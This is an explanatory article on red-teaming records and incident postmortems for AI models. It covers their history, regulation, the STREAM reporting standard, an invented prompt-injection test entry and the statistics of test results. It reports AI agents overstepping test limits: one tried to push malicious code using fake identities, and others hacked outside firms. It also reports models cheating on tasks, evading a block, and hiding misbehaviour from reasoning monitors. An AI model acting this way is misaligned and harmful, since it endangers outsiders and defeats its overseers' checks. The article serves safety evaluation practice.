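# Red-teaming records and incident postmortems as required steps in AI model development

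## What the two records are and where they came from

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A postmortem is a written account of what went wrong, why it happened, and what the organisation will change. Companies that build large AI models now write up both their red-teaming exercises and their incidents, and lawmakers in Europe and some US states have started to make parts of this work compulsory. Both practices came from other fields. Armies and computer-security teams developed red teaming, while the postmortem comes mainly from air-accident investigators and software engineers.

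A shopkeeper who asks a friend to try to walk out with an unpaid coat is red teaming. If the friend succeeds, the shopkeeper has found a blind spot without losing the coat. If a real thief takes it, the shopkeeper might meet with the staff to work out when it was taken, why nobody noticed and whether to move the mirror, and the notes from that meeting would be a postmortem.

There are examples of both in AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions red-teamers who hid malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. It also recounts what happened after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and the model began flattering its users. OpenAI later wrote that the cause may have been a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial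 alone.

Besides their timing, the two records differ in what they leave uncertain. A red-teaming record covers only what the testers chose to try, so a clean result can mean that the system is sound or that the testers didn't search thoroughly. A postmortem starts from a failure that certainly happened, but its explanation of that failure is uncertain.

### Red teaming before AI

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

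The US Navy used red teaming on its own equipment. From the early 1970s, a standing team looked for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit to put American missile submarines at risk. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board credited the team's long life to stable funding, competent people, access to the details of the submarine programme, and freedom to criticise. The team also answered to a senior official outside that programme's management who could order corrections.

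The Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found this success unusual. It called the Pentagon's overall record with red teams "mixed at best" and listed typical failures. Some teams start guessing what the sponsor wants to hear. Others work too far from the decision-makers to be heard, or leak their findings and lose the trust of the people who have to act on them. Members of the Board's task force recalled rarely getting a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams. Most of these problems reflect a trade-off between access and independence. Testers need enough access to find real problems and enough independence to report them. An AI company that sets up a red team faces the same trade-off.

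Red teaming also depends on someone senior wanting it. A former member of US Central Command's red team recalls in War on the Rocks that many commands had such teams around 2012, but that the US military later stopped investing in this kind of assumption-checking.

Red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency pioneered teams that attacked classified systems to assess their security. The current US government definition of a red team, reproduced in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's defences. Authorisation distinguishes the team from a real intruder. Emulation means that the testers copy what a plausible attacker would do, which is narrower than trying anything that might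 break the system. NIST's entry for *red team exercise* adds that the exercise should reflect real-world conditions.

Majumdar and colleagues write that few AI specialists without a military or security background had heard of red teaming when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

AI red teaming did not adopt all of the security profession's discipline. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a security team and the system's owner normally settle the scope and the rules of engagement (what the testers may and may not touch). The cyber papers also had a gap, since none described an attack on an AI component.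 Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, but leaving out the pre-engagement stage is a serious omission for anyone who later reads a test record and wants to know what the testers had permission to try.

Weaknesses found in AI models are also harder to fix than ordinary security holes, which a programmer can often fix with a small change to the code. Many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an image classifier misreads them, for more than a decade and have made little progress against them. A red-teaming record for an AI model may therefore have to include a known weakness that nobody can fix. The developer then has to rely on other layers of defence, and the record needs to list them.

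### Accident investigation and the blameless postmortem

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, adopted its first standards for accident investigations on April 11, 1951. The amendment history in ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001) shows that ICAO separated investigation from blame later, in steps. A 1975 amendment dealt with the objective of an investigation and gave certain investigation records privileged status. In 1994 ICAO added a specification that keeps any proceedings to apportion blame or liability separate from the accident investigation.

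ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* says that prevention is now the sole objective of an air accident investigation. British law uses nearly the same words, under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*. A negligent airline can still be sued, but the court case is separate, so investigators can ask questions without building a prosecution.

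Software companies borrowed the idea for outages. John Allspaw, who worked at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the reasoning in a 2012 essay, which he later reposted on the blog Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. In a blameless postmortem, engineers whose actions contributed to an accident describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they assumed. Allspaw argues that punishing an engineer teaches the others to keep quiet about details. Management then knows less about how people actually do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the next accident becomes more likely.

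Allspaw also looks for what he calls the second story of an accident. The first story ends with a person's mistake, while the second explains why the action made sense to that person at the time and treats the mistake as an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation. Allspaw denies that this excuses anyone, because the engineer who made the error takes on much of the work of preventing the next one. His essay gave little detail on method, and Etsy (2016) followed it with a guide for the people who lead the meetings.

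Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its handbook on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), gives the definition that fits AI best. A postmortem is a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions engineers took to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent it from happening again. Google tells teams to decide in advance which events need one. Common triggers include any data loss, downtime past a set threshold, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem manually. Senior engineers then review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root-cause analysis is deep enough and the resulting fixes have the right priority.

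Google gives an example of the blameless convention. An engineer pushed a release that took down a critical service for four minutes despite thorough testing. He rolled it back immediately, described the incident at a company-wide meeting in 2014, and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause. Google says it is confident that this culture has reduced its outages, but it offers no figures, and a company that invests heavily in reliability would probably have fewer outages anyway. The case for blamelessness depends more on Allspaw's argument about incentives than on measurement.

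The blameless convention has a limitation for AI because it protects individuals inside an organisation that is investigating itself. In aviation, a state investigator conducts the no-blame inquiry and separate proceedings deal with liability. A company that writes its own postmortem has neither built in, so it can be candid about an engineer's mistake and still play down the role of the executives who set the deadline.

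### The move into AI policy

Of the two records, red teaming reached AI policy first. In July 2023 several AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to test models through internal and external red teaming, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and bias. The companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of adversarial testing. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, a report by the US broadcaster KTVZ, says most of them already tested in-house. The change was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

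The promises covered only models more powerful overall than the leading models of that summer, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They included sharing information about attempts to get around safeguards and offering prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses. None of the eight promises was to explain an incident after it happened.

Three months later, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined AI red-teaming as organised testing that looks for an AI system's flaws, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. The flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as security holes. In *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition is far from the security tradition, because the testing need not concern security or imitate an attacker.

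The definition mattered because it came with a reporting requirement for developers of certain powerful models. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), expected that companies would need government guidance on which models counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later one, Executive Order 14409, offers a voluntary framework, and companies that join may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

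Postmortems came instead from rules on reporting incidents. The European Union has the most developed set, and some US states, including California, have passed their own. Ezell and colleagues note that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI referred to the chain of events behind an incident and to root cause analysis, a structured search for the conditions without which the incident would not have happened. Its drafters had not yet explained how a company should carry out this analysis.

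Definitions of an incident vary. The OECD's, which Ezell and colleagues quote, requires harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Developers also need a lower threshold, because they still need to explain why an AI agent slipped out of its test environment even if it damaged nothing. A more useful definition covers any event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

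A notice to a regulator comes before a postmortem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the formal report to an authority from the response, in which a company contains the damage and recovers. It warns that deadlines that assume the root cause analysis is finished will produce premature and unreliable reports. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it has an interest in longer deadlines. However, aviation practice supports the point. ICAO expects a preliminary report within 30 days and encourages a public final report within 12 months.

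### Where the records fall in a model's development

Developers divide the work in different ways, and the stages overlap, but five are enough to place the two records.

| Stage | What the developer does | Red-teaming record | Postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusts the model on data and feedback | Early tests on unfinished versions | After a model acts outside its limits during a training run |
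| Internal testing | Measures abilities and attacks the safeguards | The main record, in time for the release decision | After a test causes harm or leaves its permitted scope |
| Internal use | Lets staff and automated agents work with the unreleased model | Tests inside the company's own tools | After the model damages or exposes company systems |
| Release | Opens the model to customers | A public summary | After a faulty launch or update |
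| Monitoring | Watches how people use the model and handles complaints | Retests after fixes, and new attacks that outsiders report | After misuse or malfunction in the world |

Safeguards are measures that limit what a model does or what people can use it for, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring it, and isolating it from other computers. The public summary at release usually appears in a system card, where the developer describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company makes the release decision under its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold.

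The table has entries for both red teaming and postmortems at every stage, before and after release. Tests can themselves go wrong. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start with the first idea for a system, earlier than any row of the table. The teams would ask whether the problem calls for AI at all and who might turn the result against its users. Red-teaming began as a way to challenge plans, and they think testing a finished product misses that purpose. A developer of general-purpose models can only partly follow this advice because it does not know most of the uses in advance, but it can question a plan for training or internal use before carrying it out.

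### Red teaming, benchmarks and audits

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so anyone can use it to compare models. Red-teamers instead adjust each new attempt based on the model's last answer, and they report the failures they find along with the steps that produced each one.

To test whether a model refuses to help with making poisons, a benchmark tester might send it 500 dangerous requests and count the refusals. A red-teamer may spend two weeks on a single request, rewording it, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or hiding it in a document, until something works. A model can refuse all 500 benchmark requests and still give a red-teamer the dangerous information.

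Red-teaming is harder to distinguish from benchmarking when a program carries out the attacks. Testers often run a collection of known attacks against a model and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. If the collection never changes, the test is a benchmark, even if the report's title calls it red-teaming. The success rate depends heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated tries.

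An audit examines the organisation, checking whether the company did what a law, a standard or its own safety framework requires. In the poison case, the auditor would want to know whether the two weeks of testing took place, whether the testers had the access that the framework requires, who read the findings before release, and whether anyone fixed the weakness and tested again. An outside evaluator, meaning a tester whom the developer does not employ, is still red teaming when she attacks the model, and becomes an auditor only when she checks the company's conduct against a rule. Auditors can use the red-teaming record as evidence, along with any postmortem, particularly its list of corrective actions, which are the changes that the company promised to make so that the failure would not recur.

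## What a red-teaming record should contain

An auditor can check only what the testers wrote down, and the testers have to write most of it while they work. Someone who reconstructs an exercise a month later will remember the attack that worked and forget the dozens that failed, although the failures show how hard the team tried. It makes sense to keep the record in chronological order.

### From the plan to the sign-off

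The plan starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want, and which of the model's abilities would help them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, illustrates the intended precision with an invented example. A small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 wants to make one of the most tightly controlled biological agents. From that description, testers know what budget and skills to imitate.

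The scope covers which parts of the system the testers will attack, what they may not touch, and who can stop the testing. Majumdar and colleagues want the system's owners to write down what the system must never do, because this often reveals unstated assumptions.

The team should also decide before testing which results would change the release decision. In one of STREAM's examples, a developer tells two government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. If the developer set that limit after seeing a result of 45%, it could choose 50% so that the condition wasn't met.

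Developers often test several versions of a model before release, and an early one may be weaker than the one customers get. The record should therefore identify the exact build tested, whether customers will get that build, and which safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. Testing without them imitates an attacker who has already found a way around them. The version without safeguards does not always score higher. In OpenAI's report on its o1 model, it scored lower on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also makes it less capable.

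The record should also describe the testers' skills, hours and tools. Finding no jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) means much less after one afternoon of testing than after six weeks. STREAM's example answer lists 47 jailbreaking techniques and 240 person-hours. The record should also state which languages the testers used, since Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is in English.

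Testers should log every attempt, including the failures, along with the model's settings, the tools it had, and a transcript of what it did in each run. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate describes one session and may change if the session is repeated. They suggest repeating the session and treating the results as a sample. They also warn that the rate means little if the attacks don't fit the product, as when testers send a bank's chatbot prompts unrelated to banking. Testers should also record who or what judged whether each attempt succeeded, because an automated judge will miss some successes and report others that never happened.

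Each finding needs the steps that produced it and a severity rating with reasons. Sinha and colleagues suggest cataloguing types of weakness separately from specific cases, as computer security researchers do. A developer can block one wording of an attack while other attacks of the same type still work, so a record that lists only the wording would make the problem look solved.

Each fix needs an owner and a deadline, and someone then has to attack the system again. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend checking whether the fix has caused new problems, such as a filter that now blocks harmless requests. Without this cycle of fixing and retesting, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They agree that a company need not fix everything its red team finds, but somebody with authority then has to accept the remaining risk under their own name. The record should show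 how long that person had to study the results and who disagreed.

### What human, automated and expert testers leave behind

Human red-teamers need to record their reasoning alongside their transcripts so that others can follow the same route later. A transcript shows what they typed but not why, and two red-teamers who get the same answer from a model may try different things next.

Automated red teaming leaves a much fuller log. A program can send thousands of attacks overnight and repeat them next month. The record has to identify the collection of attacks, the program that generated or varied them, and the program that judged the answers, including its error rate. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual testing as slow, costly and inconsistent, and they favour automation. But one of the studies they review, on the red teaming of 100 AI products, concluded that automation widens coverage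 while human oversight is still indispensable. They also describe ASTRAL, a tool that found substantially more unsafe behaviour by writing new test prompts instead of drawing on a fixed set. A later team can't repeat such a test unless the first team saved every prompt.

Some questions need specialists because most testers can't tell, for example, whether a model's recipe for a toxin would work. Sinha and colleagues recommend chemists or virologists for weapons risks and psychologists for harm to users' mental health. These experts mainly record judgements, which are hard to weigh without knowing their qualifications, the instructions they followed when grading answers, and how often they disagreed with one another. Their transcripts may also be dangerous, so a developer might keep a restricted copy and publish a summary.

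Most serious exercises will mix the three, and the record should report each one's results separately. If a program sends 5,000 attacks and a virologist sends 50, readers can learn almost nothing about the virologist's results from the overall success rate.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM stands for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its authors come from universities, research organisations and testing groups, and they consulted 23 outside experts, some at AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups.

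| Group | Criteria | What a developer has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would count for or against a dangerous ability, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well the grading held up |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the active safeguards, and the methods for drawing out the model's full ability |
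| Model performance | 3 | Average or top scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusions, what would have overturned them, forecasts, time for review before release, and disagreements |

A grader gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each where it meets only the stated minimum. Some criteria are alternatives. For instance, of the nine on test construction, three apply only when people grade the answers and three only when a program does. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. A developer gets no credit for details that it published only outside the report. It may leave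 out hazardous details if it has given them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

The standard measures only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for fully describing a badly designed test. Version 1 covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues say that it is not sufficient for red teaming and that some of its criteria may need adapting.

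The groups of criteria on elicitation and interpretation would carry over to red teaming almost unchanged. The group on test construction is written for a benchmark's fixed questions and scoring, so a red-teaming version would need to replace it with the rules of engagement, the log of attempts and the reason the testers stopped when they did. It would also need severity ratings, fixes and retests. Version 1 has no criteria for any of these, which is reasonable for a benchmark that measures an ability and leaves nothing to repair.

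No later version that covers red teaming seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, fills part of the gap. It recommends that developers report how easily people can get past the safeguards, how the model performs once they have, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Developers would report this for each major way they offer the model, because safeguards may differ between customers. They would also explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings, which comes close to requiring a retest. But the proposal covers only biological misuse, and GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

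### A completed entry

The following entry is invented. A company is about to release Heron 3, an assistant that reads a user's email and can send files.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider with ordinary computer skills wants a confidential file. The outsider can email the user but has no access to the user's account. |
| Scope | Testers attack Heron 3 with its email and file tools. They may not touch the company's real mail server or contact real people. Heron 3 must never send a file to an address that the user has not approved. |
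| Result that blocks release | More than one success in 1,000 runs with all safeguards on. |
| Version | Build 412 of March 2. The release version will have one more week of safety training. |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and an email filter stay on. A confirmation step, which asks the user before a file leaves, is off in half the runs. |
| Testers | Two security engineers and a records manager, 120 hours in total, working in English and Spanish, with a program that rewrites emails. |
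| Procedure | The team wrote 20 emails with hidden instructions, and the program made nine variants of each, for 200 emails in all. Each email ran ten times, five with the confirmation step and five without. A script played the user. Two people read every apparent success. The team kept all transcripts. |
| Containment | The accounts are fictitious and sit on a separate network with no route to the internet. An engineer tried to reach an outside address before the first run and failed. A second engineer watched the runs live and could stop them. Nothing left the network. |
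| Finding | Heron 3 sent the file to an unapproved address in 46 of 1,000 runs without the confirmation step (4.6%) and in 3 of 1,000 with it (0.3%). Type: hidden instructions in material that the model reads. Specific case: instructions in a forwarded email thread. |
| Severity | High. One email is enough, the sender needs no special skill, and nobody can call the file back. |
| Fixes | Retrain the filter on forwarded threads. Add a rule outside the model that blocks files to any address missing from a list that only the user can edit. Owner: head of the mail team. Deadline: March 20. |
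| Retest | On March 24 a tester from another team ran build 431, the release version, on the 200 old emails and 50 new ones, ten times each, with all safeguards on. The old emails never worked. With the new ones, Heron 3 tried to send the file in 2 of 500 runs, and the rule blocked both attempts. The filter wrongly stopped 9 of 300 ordinary emails, up from 6 before the fix. |
| Sign-off and remaining risk | The head of release accepted the remaining risk on March 27, after three days with the results. One tester objected that 50 new emails were too few. Heron 3 still obeys hidden instructions now and then, so users depend on the rule. The team will test again after any change to the tools or any outside report of a new attack. |

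If the company had published only one figure, it would have been 49 successes in 2,000 runs, or about 2.5%, which doesn't describe the assistant either with or without the confirmation step. The retest would also have been misleading if the tester had used only the old emails, because the weakness would have seemed to be gone. The tester's objection about the 50 new emails is fair, and how many attempts are enough is a statistical question.

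### How published model reports compare

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues reviewed the shortcomings of model reports, also called system cards. Companies did fairly well on the first item of the Heron entry, since many of them have safety frameworks that describe the threats they worry about most, and they can reuse that text.

The items on version and safeguards were weaker. Some companies reported results only for models with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak. Readers often couldn't tell from the items on testers and their effort whether a low score meant the model lacked the ability or the testers hadn't tried hard enough to draw it out.

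A report might describe only part of the procedure. OpenAI disclosed in its o3 report that it had rewritten a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols as open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues think such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can follow them only if the developer documents them well. Many companies also left key numbers out of their findings or claimed that a model scored above the human average without saying which people that average came from.

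The sign-off is the item companies have most reason to leave vague, since safety teams had only hours or days to interpret the results before some past releases. The published reports went further than the Heron entry on one point, because OpenAI and Anthropic both said how long they expected a model just below a risk threshold to stay below it.

This evidence concerns capability tests more than red teaming, and it does not cover fixes and retests. It is also old for this field. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, and companies may well have changed their habits since. The paper argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

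### Recording the safety of the test itself

The Heron entry has a line on containment, which neither STREAM nor the GovAI proposal's recommendations would require. The incidents of summer 2026 are the reason to include it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* in August. AISI had set AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times with seven models. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour they stopped the runs and isolated the machines. In 10 of the runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities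 to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none broke out of its test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as evaluators commonly did when they wanted to see the most a model could do. The problems it later identified seem like things a test record should cover. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had no monitoring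 designed to watch the test live. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

Requiring someone to record a dated reason for internet access, and to renew it for each new model, might have prompted that review. AISI now requires its staff to justify the access each time. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

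In the same week, Meta disclosed an incident with a different cause. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's service during a test by Irregular, a security firm Meta uses. Irregular had set up the test environment wrongly, which gave the model unintended internet access. Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular and promised a full retrospective. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* (Hindustan Times) cites a report by The Information that the model also altered the other company's internal systems. Irregular replied that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or done anything sophisticated.

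Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) distinguishes access that AISI allowed on purpose from access that came from Irregular's error. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported a similar breach in an environment that Irregular had built, and Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. A developer that hires a firm like Irregular should therefore record who built the environment, who confirmed that it was closed, and how they confirmed it. In the Heron entry, an engineer tried to get out of the environment before the first run. That check takes little effort and would probably have caught a plain configuration error.

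Irregular later described its response in *Addressing Recent Incidents* and announced a white paper on running hacking tests securely. A critic told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", since it gave no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no criteria for checking the improvements. A red-teaming record should give an owner, a deadline and a way to check each fix, whether the fault was in the test or in the model.

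The record should also preserve what the testers told the model about its surroundings, and the model's written reasoning where it exists. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the AISI test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence, though a tester who reads "this is only a simulation" in a transcript may be tempted to drop the finding.

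## How much a red-teaming result can prove

A red-teamer who gets a model to send out a confidential file once, and keeps the transcript, has proved that the model can do it. Even a thousand failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't, and how strong that evidence is depends on the number of attempts and how closely the test resembled real use.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a model fails each attempt independently with probability p. The probability that it gets through n attempts without failing is (1 − p)^n. After such a run, statisticians by convention rule out any p that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The largest p they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

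After 300 attempts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A model that fails once in every hundred attempts would pass such a test about one time in 20. The probability that the true rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely failures seemed before the test.

If each attempt has probability p of causing a failure, a user's chance of causing at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a failure rate of 1%, a user who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

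| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate still possible (95% bound) | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The company in the invented Heron 3 example set its limit at one success in 1,000 runs. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below that limit, it needed about 3,000 clean runs, but its retest had only 2,500. The tester who objected that 50 new emails were too few had an even better argument, because repeated runs of the same email are not independent. An email that fails once will probably fail again. If none of 50 different emails gets a file out, as many as 6% of all such emails might still work.

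OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reports the company's automated tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, a large improvement over 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker with a 0.21% chance on each try would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 tries.

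### Why real red teaming breaks the assumptions

Good red-teamers learn from each answer, so their attempts aren't independent. Their two-hundredth attempt may be far more likely to work than their first, and if so, the formula for k attempts understates what a persistent attacker can do. For the same reason, 300 failed attempts by a skilled tester are better evidence of safety than 300 failed attempts with random prompts, but no formula can calculate how much better.

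Some attacks are also much easier than others. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks, used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. OpenAI reports averages of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average of 8.5% over 15 attempts is consistent with very different chances over 100. If every scenario were equally hard, it would mean about 0.6% per attempt and about 45% over 100 attempts. But if attacks nearly always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the chance would stay close to 8.5%.

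A failure rate also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks comes from programs instructed to beat its earlier models, so the company warns that those models' scores do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a test with the opposite problem, since everyday coding gives a model few reasons to misbehave. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The LessWrong forum post *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) from flags on such mundane tasks. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company.

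Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the flags are reliable, finding none in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a rate of one such event in every 18,000 tasks. The formulas also assume that p stays constant, but it changes whenever developers retrain a model or give it new tools.

### Effort, time, grading and versions

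Cutting runs short can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected to withstand every model released in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take control of the network, while GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so if AISI had stopped each run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of that model's successes as failures. AISI had already found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable a model appears.

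Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI describes the Zero Energy results as a minimum because the models can probably do more. But some conditions made the test easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff responded to the attack, and a network error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The sample was also small. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in 20.

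The time that red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The department credits better safeguards, although AISI could still get past those of every system it tested. A team with only an hour might have broken the older model and found nothing in the newer one, even though both were vulnerable. As safeguards improve, developers need to test for longer for a clean result to be equally strong evidence.

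Outside testers rarely control how long they have to test a model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra before release. On two of those days, Apollo had fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read.

**Grading.** Testers can disagree about what counts as a failure, and the choice can change the result more than any sampling error. OpenAI tested how models behave after a second model blocks one of their commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command after the block message had told it not to. It exploited a flaw in the set-up in only 0.3% of runs. OpenAI counted both as failures, but counting only the exploits would have made the reported rate about 17 times lower. For this reason, STREAM asks developers to report how well graders agree.

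When failures are rare, most of the runs an automated grader flags can be harmless. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of 10,000 runs, and the grader catches 80% of real failures but also flags 1% of harmless runs. It will flag about 108 runs, of which only eight are real failures, so someone has to read them all. Missed failures also make a clean result weaker evidence. If this grader finds no failures in 300 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.25%, because the 3/n bound must be divided by the share of failures the grader catches.

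The grader may also depend on evidence that the model controls. OpenAI's monitoring program judged the replayed coding tasks partly by reading each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Missed misbehaviour could therefore explain part of the drop from 73 serious flags to 34. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so the doubt mainly concerns subtler misbehaviour.

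Checking only the final answer can also mislead. AISI tested models for cheating, that is, acting outside the scope of a task to complete it, and every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning. A grading program that checks only for the right answer would count some of these runs as evidence of ability.

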